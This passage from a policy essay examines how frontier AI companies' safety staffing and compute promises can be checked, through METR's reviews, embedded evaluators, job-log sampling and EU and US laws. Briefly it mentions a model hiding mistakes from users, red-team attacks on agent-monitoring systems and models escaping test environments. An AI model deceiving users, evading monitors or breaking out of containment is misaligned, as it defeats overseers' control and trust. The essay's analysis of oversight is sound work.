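The reporting requirement is similarly loose. A Delaware public benefit corporation must tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has promoted its stated benefit. It can choose its own standards, and the law doesn't require it to disclose a safety budget or have anyone check the statement. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

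A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped its status by May 2024, while Musk was fighting OpenAI's plans to restructure. Anthropic's founders seem more attached to their company's purpose, but that is a reason to trust the founders rather than the legal status, since the same seven people could have delayed Mythos at an ordinary company they controlled.

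Kreps thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A board could prepare for that without a new legal status by requiring management to report safety staff and compute separately every quarter, and to ask the directors before cutting either by more than a tenth. If safety had 3 units of compute, management could move up to 0.3 units without asking. A larger cut would need a recorded vote, and the directors would have to decide before the missing research could affect a release.

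## What outside evaluators can verify

If a board asks for quarterly figures on safety staff and compute, management will prepare them. Few directors have the time or skills to check them against the company's records, so someone else would have to. Outsiders already assess frontier developers in four ways, which differ mainly in what the assessor can see.

| Check | What the assessor sees | Could it show that promised safety work went unfunded? |
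|---|---|---|
| Rating from public documents | Policies, model reports, help pages, sometimes survey answers | Only if the company published its spending or missed a public deadline |
| Test of a model | How the model behaves | No. A bad result doesn't show what the company spent |
| Review of a risk report | The report, some internal documents, answers from staff | Only if the report covers resources or the reviewer asks about them |
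| Work inside the company | Internal systems, records and staff | Yes, if the access includes compute and staffing records |

Ratings based on public documents can only reflect what a company discloses. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites a help page and documents published with Anthropic's models in an entry on how the company collects data from the web. The Future of Life Institute's index adds a survey, which companies can decline to answer.

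Model tests produce firmer evidence, but about how a model behaves rather than what its developer spent on safety. Suppose a tester finds that a new model hides its mistakes from users in 5 percent of trials. The developer could have had 20 researchers working on the problem without success, or none at all, and the test result would be the same.

Evaluators can also test a company's safety systems. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such tests come closer to checking whether a company has kept a promise to monitor its agents, because they show that a monitoring system exists, though not how many people maintain it.

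### METR's review of a risk report

In a risk report, a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 report covered models that automate research and development, which could lead to more dangerous models faster than people can check them. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

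METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an assessment based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied on the survey because most of its tests of how well models work by themselves had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

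METR concluded that the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent. Employees could also have guessed from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule the capability out. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

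METR also objected to the argument itself. Showing that a model can't fully replace researchers doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction.

Anthropic had written that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never answered the question directly. METR learned this from its correspondence with the company. Readers of the public report could not have found it there.

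In response, Anthropic planned to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR updated its review on the assumption that Anthropic would make these changes, and withdrew its objection to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. METR's main finding was still that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

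The review found a weak argument and a factual error, but correcting the text didn't require Anthropic to give anyone more staff or compute. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review but didn't, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

A reviewer of a risk report starts from the claims a company has chosen to make. If the report doesn't mention how many engineers work on security, the reviewer has no figure to dispute, but could ask for one. For an earlier review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. In the 2026 review, METR suggested that Anthropic track its spending on the inputs to AI research, as an early sign of faster progress. If Anthropic split that spending by purpose, the records would show what share went to safety.

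Anthropic's trustees have the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. They had not requested one for the August 2026 report when thezvi (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has since reviewed two sections of that report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses several companies. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals instead of before each release. This suits research that no release depends on, which would otherwise go unchecked because it has no launch date. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, then approved which of that information it could disclose.

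### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim.

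METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It had internal test scores, records of training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents over time, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index. For the central measurement, METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, using data that included three models Anthropic had not released. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

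METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez reports that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and now rose by 19, about 7 of the 9 extra points would come from AI's help.

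METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed doesn't carry over to the whole company.

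Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. If she is right, the safeguards Anthropic planned are due now. Outside measurements like this make it harder for a company to postpone a conditional promise by being slow to notice that the condition has been met.

The study wasn't designed to find out whether anyone had paid for those safeguards, although headcounts and compute records are much of what an evaluator would need. Readers also can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a founder who is now the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could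 give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason to hide what caused a speed-up, but a much weaker one for hiding what percentage of compute went to safety, because a competitor would learn very little from that figure.

### Embedded evaluators

METR did that study separately from its role as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

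Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will sometimes share design details after an internal review if the stakes justify it, and it encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The six work under binding agreements and can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

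METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what the company removed. These terms are much better for readers than those of the November study, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. They followed hard bargaining, and Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

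Anthropic has created three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier examine narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier.

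OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in November. They include METR, which therefore works inside both companies.

#### Who pays them, and who can dismiss them

Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI fund METR. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably manage without free use of the models. But only the developers can give it access to unreleased models and internal records, so it has some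 reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

The companies also choose their evaluators. METR presumably decides which of its employees to send, but Anthropic controls access to its building and systems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published who can dismiss an evaluator, on what grounds, or how much notice the company must give. A developer that could end the arrangement the week before a critical report would have considerable influence, even without a veto. One remedy would be a fixed term, with the evaluator having the right to publish a final report if the company ends it early.

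Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that the team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has about 880 employees for each of the six evaluators, so he is probably right about a general audit. The evaluators can more easily check a narrow question, such as whether a safety team received the compute it was promised, because they can take a sample.

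### How to check a compute pledge

Suppose a developer promises to use 10 percent of its research compute for safety during one quarter and later reports that it did. Its research used 100 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), equivalent to about 46,000 chips running continuously for 90 days. The company labels 10 million of those hours as safety work.

Before the quarter begins, the evaluator and the company need a written rule for classifying work. Otherwise the company can choose whichever definition produces 10 percent. The rule must determine how to count projects that serve both safety and capability. Anthropic's rule, which counts evenly balanced projects as capability work, would work.

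The evaluator then needs the job logs. The software that assigns chips to jobs can record who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The evaluator should have a copy of the logs that the company's staff can't edit, and it should include jobs that failed or were stopped early.

Logs can look complete and still omit work, so the evaluator compares them with the company's total compute. Suppliers' invoices and counts of installed chips show how many chip-hours the company had. That total, minus idle time, repairs and work for customers, should match the research logs. Suppose research used 100 million chip-hours, of which 10 million were labelled as safety. If the company left a training run of 25 million chip-hours out of the logs, safety's share would appear to be 13 percent instead of 10. The comparison would expose the missing 25 million. The company might instead record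 the run as work for customers, so the evaluator would also have to compare the compute recorded as customer work with what customers actually used.

Next the evaluator draws a random sample from the 10 million chip-hours labelled as safety. Sampling chip-hours is better than sampling jobs, because one large job can use more compute than a thousand small ones. For each hour drawn, the evaluator finds the job that used it, reads the plan and the results, and talks to the researcher if the purpose is unclear. The evaluator should choose the period and draw the sample after the quarter has ended, so the company can't prepare.

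Suppose the evaluator draws 200 hours and finds that 110 were clearly safety work, 60 were clearly capability work and 30 are disputed. Applied to all 10 million hours, these proportions give 5.5 million hours of safety work if none of the disputed hours count and 7 million if they all do. Sampling error could move either figure by about 0.7 million. The company therefore delivered roughly 5.5–7 percent of its research compute, well short of the 10 percent it promised, however the disputes are resolved.

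If the promise had been 6 percent, the result would be close enough for the disputed cases to matter a great deal. A second reviewer who hadn't seen the company's labels could apply the written rule to all 30. If the two reviewers still disagreed, the evaluator could publish both totals and describe the kinds of project in dispute. A larger sample would also help.

The company might reply that some of its safety work was in the 90 million hours labelled as capability. If just 2 percent of those hours were safety work, the company's safety total would rise by 1.8 million hours. The evaluator can test the claim with a second sample from those 90 million hours.

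#### Relabelled work

A company that is short of safety hours can relabel some capability projects as safety work. For example, a manager might rename a project that trains a model to finish long programming tasks "agent reliability". The logs would be complete and the totals would match the invoices, so only someone who examined the project itself would notice.

Random sampling limits how much a company can gain by relabelling hours, because managers don't know which hours the evaluator will examine. If the company relabelled 30 percent of its reported safety hours, a sample of 20 hours would miss all the relabelled ones less than once in a thousand tries. If it relabelled only 2 percent, a sample of 20 would miss them about two times in three, and a sample of 200 about one time in 57. But relabelling 2 percent would gain the company only 0.2 million hours, or 0.2 percent of its research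 compute.

These odds assume that the evaluator always recognises relabelled work. If good paperwork disguised half of the 60 capability hours in the sample, the evaluator would conclude that safety received 7–8.5 percent instead of 5.5–7. Drawing 2,000 hours instead of 200 would reduce the error due to chance, but the evaluator would misclassify disguised work just as often, so the estimate would look more precise and still be too high.

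A better defence is to find out how the company used the work. If it used the results of the "agent reliability" project mainly to raise the next model's programming scores, the evaluator can reclassify the hours. Private interviews with staff, which METR has asked developers to allow, would also help. The safety team may be the best source, because if the company counts the project against a fixed safety allotment, the team loses those hours and has a strong reason to tell the evaluator.

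AI agents make classification harder because they can start far more jobs than people could review. A company may want to use another model to sort them. Business Today reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. An evaluator could check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, paying particular attention to large jobs.

A company could also meet its quota with real but useless safety work, such as running the same test a thousand times. Evaluators would probably discover this by asking who requested each sampled job and what anyone did with the result.

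Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and it isn't clear whether the agreed redactions cover those details. But an evaluator could write that safety received 5.5–7 percent of research compute, rather than the promised 10 percent, without disclosing how many chips the company has.

The same method could settle part of the argument over OpenAI's 2023 pledge. If OpenAI has kept its job logs since then, its embedded evaluators could start using the method before the pledge's four years end in July 2027. Otherwise, they would have to estimate the early years from old budgets and the memories of team members, most of whom have left.

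## What laws and government agreements require

Embedded evaluators see a developer's records with the developer's permission, but a law can force a developer to disclose facts. It can also require the developer to supply resources, keep its published promises or hire an auditor. Most new AI laws rely on disclosure and published promises. The main rule about resources comes from the European Union.

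### The EU's resource measure

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention budgets. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail.

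Under Measure 8.2 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, information and compute, and must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

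The measure doesn't set an amount, a share or a period. The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk, which is hardly more precise than the "sufficient resources" that companies promised in Seoul. But a regulator can disagree with a company's reading of the Code, while each company judges for itself whether it has kept the Seoul promise.

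An appendix on testing is more specific, requiring that teams evaluating models have adequate staff, engineering support and a compute budget large enough for long tests and repeat runs. They must also have enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A similar schedule would now be hard to reconcile with the Code.

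The Code gives most help to safety work that releases already depend on. Suppose an evaluation team asks for 500 chips to repeat a test that gave an unclear result, and management gives it 100. If the team can't finish the repeat before the release, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the Act, could point to a specific failure. If the 500 chips were instead for a study of models that might exist in three years, the AI Office would have to argue that the study was necessary to manage the risks of the company's models, and the company could reply that it had met every testing requirement without it.

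Signatories must also send the AI Office a report, before or soon after they put a model on the market, that describes the resources internal and outside evaluators received. This is close to compulsory disclosure of a safety budget, but the disclosure covers only evaluation. The public may never see it, because companies publish a summary only where that is needed to deal with systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

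The Code also addresses the conflict of interest between safety and capability work. One accepted way to comply with its measure on responsibilities includes giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk and having an executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitor that risk. Anthropic's chief science officer would probably not have qualified for this monitoring role when he was its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Companies can propose a different arrangement.

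### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the resource measure. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

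Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. Following the Code can help them show that they comply, but it isn't conclusive evidence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta, which didn't sign, has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55, and it has made no promise about resources.

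The obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut off access to the EU market.

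Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than five times what its safety compute may have cost in the first half of 2026. The threat of such a fine could change a company's budget, but only if the company thought the European Commission was likely to impose it.

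So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

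She described questions about incidents, outside testing and monitoring after release. She didn't mention staff or compute. The AI Office could ask about staff and compute too, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show on request that they have followed the Code. Refusing to fund a required safeguard would seem to be one of those decisions.

A dispute over whether the Act covers failures during testing weakens the threat of enforcement. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts say it doesn't apply to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission argues that the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission may struggle to enforce the resource measure during development, when much safety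 work takes place, even though the Code covers a model's whole life.

The AI Office is also short of resources. It had about 125 staff in October, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thought that was far too few. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had endorsed a target of 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027.

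### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover topics including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, model weight security and internal governance to ensure the company carries out its plans.

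SB 53 thus turns some of a company's promises into legal duties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The law doesn't require a safety budget or an outside audit. A company that promises in its framework to have 40 people test each new model has to provide them, but if it promises only "appropriate staffing", the state would have to show that the staffing was inappropriate by the company's own vague standard.

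A dispute in February 2026 showed how much the wording of a framework matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

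SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that claimed to have 40 testers when it had 15 could break this rule as well as the duty to follow its framework.

The law protects employees who report problems, mainly those who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A researcher whose team didn't get the 500 chips promised in the framework would have a good basis for a report. Without that promise, the researcher would have to link the shortage to a specific danger, which could be hard if the unfinished experiment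 was meant to find that danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is similar in design to California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and the final act relies on published frameworks and reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state sets a minimum for safety staff or compute.

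### Weakening the promise first

Under SB 53, a company can usually avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Suppose a company's framework guarantees its testing team 5,000 chips. If the company deletes the guarantee on 1 March and takes away 2,000 chips on 2 March, it has followed its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. If it takes the chips on 1 March but doesn't delete the guarantee until 15 March, it has broken its framework for two weeks.

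The justification is still useful because it gives outsiders a dated explanation to dispute, but the law doesn't require the explanation to be good. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, and it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its general commitment to pause that month.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one it must legally follow. The law probably requires Anthropic to follow its "frontier compliance framework", which Nathan Calvin considers weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. That would leave Anthropic freer to revise the policy. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if Anthropic misdescribed how it was following the policy.

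The EU's Code makes it somewhat harder for companies to weaken their safety frameworks. Signatories have to explain each change in a log, check at least once a year whether they have followed their framework, and record any failures and why they happened. The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art", so a company that deleted an important safeguard could fall below the standard even if it announced the change. But signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and if several leading developers dropped the same safeguard, the state of the art would be harder to define.

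These laws may also discourage precise promises. The attorney general can check a published number, so publishing one carries much more legal risk than promising "appropriate resources." A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to leave staff and compute figures out of its framework, even if the developer fully intended to provide those resources.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

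Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers, which the California and New York laws above do not. The audits begin in 2028, after OpenAI's four-year compute pledge ends. How much they help safety budgets will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors check a company's conduct against its own framework, they could confirm that it has the 40 testers it promised, but they would have no basis for objecting if the framework promised none.

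California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 concern outsiders who check AI systems. The version of SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Critics of such schemes worry that certifiers will compete for clients by being lenient. An early version of AB 1405 would have partly addressed that worry by requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Such rules could make a report on safety resources more trustworthy, but they don't require a developer to spend anything.

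### False statements to investors and customers

Older laws also apply to what companies say about their safety spending. US securities law bans false or misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. In an ordinary fraud case, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. If the statement is in a prospectus, they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so the company can owe damages for an honest mistake.

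The more precise a statement is, the easier it is to challenge.

| Statement | What a challenger would need to show |
|---|---|
| "Safety received 10 percent of our research compute last quarter." | The true share, from the job logs, and that the difference mattered |
| "Safety will receive 10 percent next year." | Usually that the company didn't intend this, or knew it was unrealistic, when it made the statement |
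| "We devote significant resources to safety." | Some specific fact that makes the statement misleading |

In two cases from other industries, courts treated specific claims differently from generic ones. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims about safety, including the injury rates it had reported. A federal court allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had said it put significant resources into following the law. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on.

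OpenAI's compute pledge falls between these two cases. It included a number, but it was a promise about future conduct and had no yearly schedule. A challenger would probably have to prove what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023. The refused requests came later, and a refusal in 2024 is consistent with either an insincere promise or a sincere one that managers abandoned when chips ran short.

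A listed company can also choose not to disclose its safety spending. Anthropic, whose shares have traded since November 2026, did not state its safety spending in its prospectus. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that an omission is fraud under the main antifraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Securities rules also require a prospectus to include specific information, but this covers total research and development spending, not a separate figure for safety.

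Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July carries more legal risk than saying nothing on the subject in its prospectus. If the true figure were 2 percent and the company knew it, investors could argue that it had misled them. They would still need to show that the difference mattered to them and that they lost money when the truth came out. That could be hard, because some investors would welcome lower spending on safety. Their case would be stronger if a model caused a disaster and the share price fell.

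Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. For example, a hospital might have been misled if it chose a model because the developer claimed to have 200 safety researchers when it had 50. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties sooner. But the hospital would need to have seen the claim and cared about it, and most customers probably never read a developer's statements about compute.

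These laws protect people who relied on a statement. Someone who was harmed by a neglected safety problem but had never bought the company's shares or products would need a different kind of claim.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

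Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent board committee will oversee all this and receive the reports.

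The accord names a responsible body inside each company and provides for an outside check, which OpenAI's compute pledge lacked. But it specifies no quantity, total or period. The companies promised to "empower" the internal team, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and a team of three people could satisfy that wording. All of the companies except xAI had used the same verb about their trust and safety teams in the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues later found enough public evidence that companies had kept this promise for only two of the 16 that signed.

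The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *US AI accord* (Kumari) points out that it doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and agree on what the auditor will examine. An earlier executive order, from June 2026, concerns the government's access to models rather than safety budgets. It asks companies for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026).

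Some of what the accord describes already existed. OpenAI has had an independent safety committee since 2024, though it now belongs to the foundation that controls the company. The clearest progress since September is Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators. Both companies had promised these more than two weeks before they signed the accord, so the accord probably didn't cause them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they do not appear to have published any.

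The accord could still have indirect legal effects. If a publicly traded signatory told investors that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the statement could violate securities law. A company that did nothing and made no claims about it would face less legal risk.

### The case for self-regulation, and the case against

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. A stronger argument for self-regulation is that developers know their models better than any regulator does, and good tests change quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because they could miss new risks. A law that prescribed particular tests would have the same problem and take longer to correct.

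Regulation also takes up safety researchers' time. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 10 of them spend half their time preparing reports for regulators in the EU, California and New York. The company loses the equivalent of five full-time researchers, although it could hire compliance staff to do the reporting instead. It might also count the reporting hours as safety work. Voluntary commitments can produce results too. For example, Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards under its own policy before SB 53 became law.

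The main argument against self-regulation is that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's defence of dropping its commitment to pause supports this argument. If competition keeps a developer from slowing down, a rule that binds all developers would remove much of the difficulty. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules, and Amodei wants Anthropic's 14-day wait to become a longer legal requirement. Their support may be partly self-interested, because large companies can pay for compliance more easily than small ones.

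Companies also don't pay for all the harm their models might do, so they will tend to underestimate how much they should spend on safety. Even employees who disagree with the company's estimate may be unable to change it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as saying that staff at AI companies "feel powerless to control the pace of change".

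The argument that officials lack expertise is convincing when a government wants to choose research projects or testing methods. It is much weaker against compulsory disclosure, because an official can require an audited figure for the staff and compute that safety received without understanding how a model works. The accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress enacted those steps word for word, every developer would need an auditor and a board committee, but none would have to give its safety team a minimum amount of compute.

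## Proposals to reserve a share of computing power for safety

The idea of a minimum share for safety is older than the accord. In 2023 and again in a 2024 paper, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites the call as a forerunner of today's proposals. No frontier developer appears to have adopted the figure. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of it. The two aren't strictly comparable, though, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety.

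### Proposals that fund safety work

The most detailed current proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in about a week and calls tentative. US law would require each frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers, and to use at least another 25 percent for safety research that it publishes or donate it to safety non-profits. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so the proposal would slow AI progress as well as fund safety work. Anthropic's safety work may have taken about 4 percent of all its compute in the first half of 2026, so a 25 percent minimum would be roughly six times that share.

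The think tank IFP proposes that, if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the government should give companies incentives to move compute and talent out of that research. The resources could go either to making the research safer or to spreading existing AI more widely, so a company could respond by selling more to customers and giving its safety team nothing.

### Proposals that buy time

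In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law with five parts: risk assessments before training, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and measures to control the pace of development. According to Mathur, regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. None of the five parts sets a minimum for safety funding, staff or compute.

One of the limits is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help build later ones. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the shorter wait to investor pressure. If safety researchers were exempt, as they are in that trial, they would have a better research tool for up to three months, but no extra chips to run it on. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models at least nine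 months old to help with AI research.

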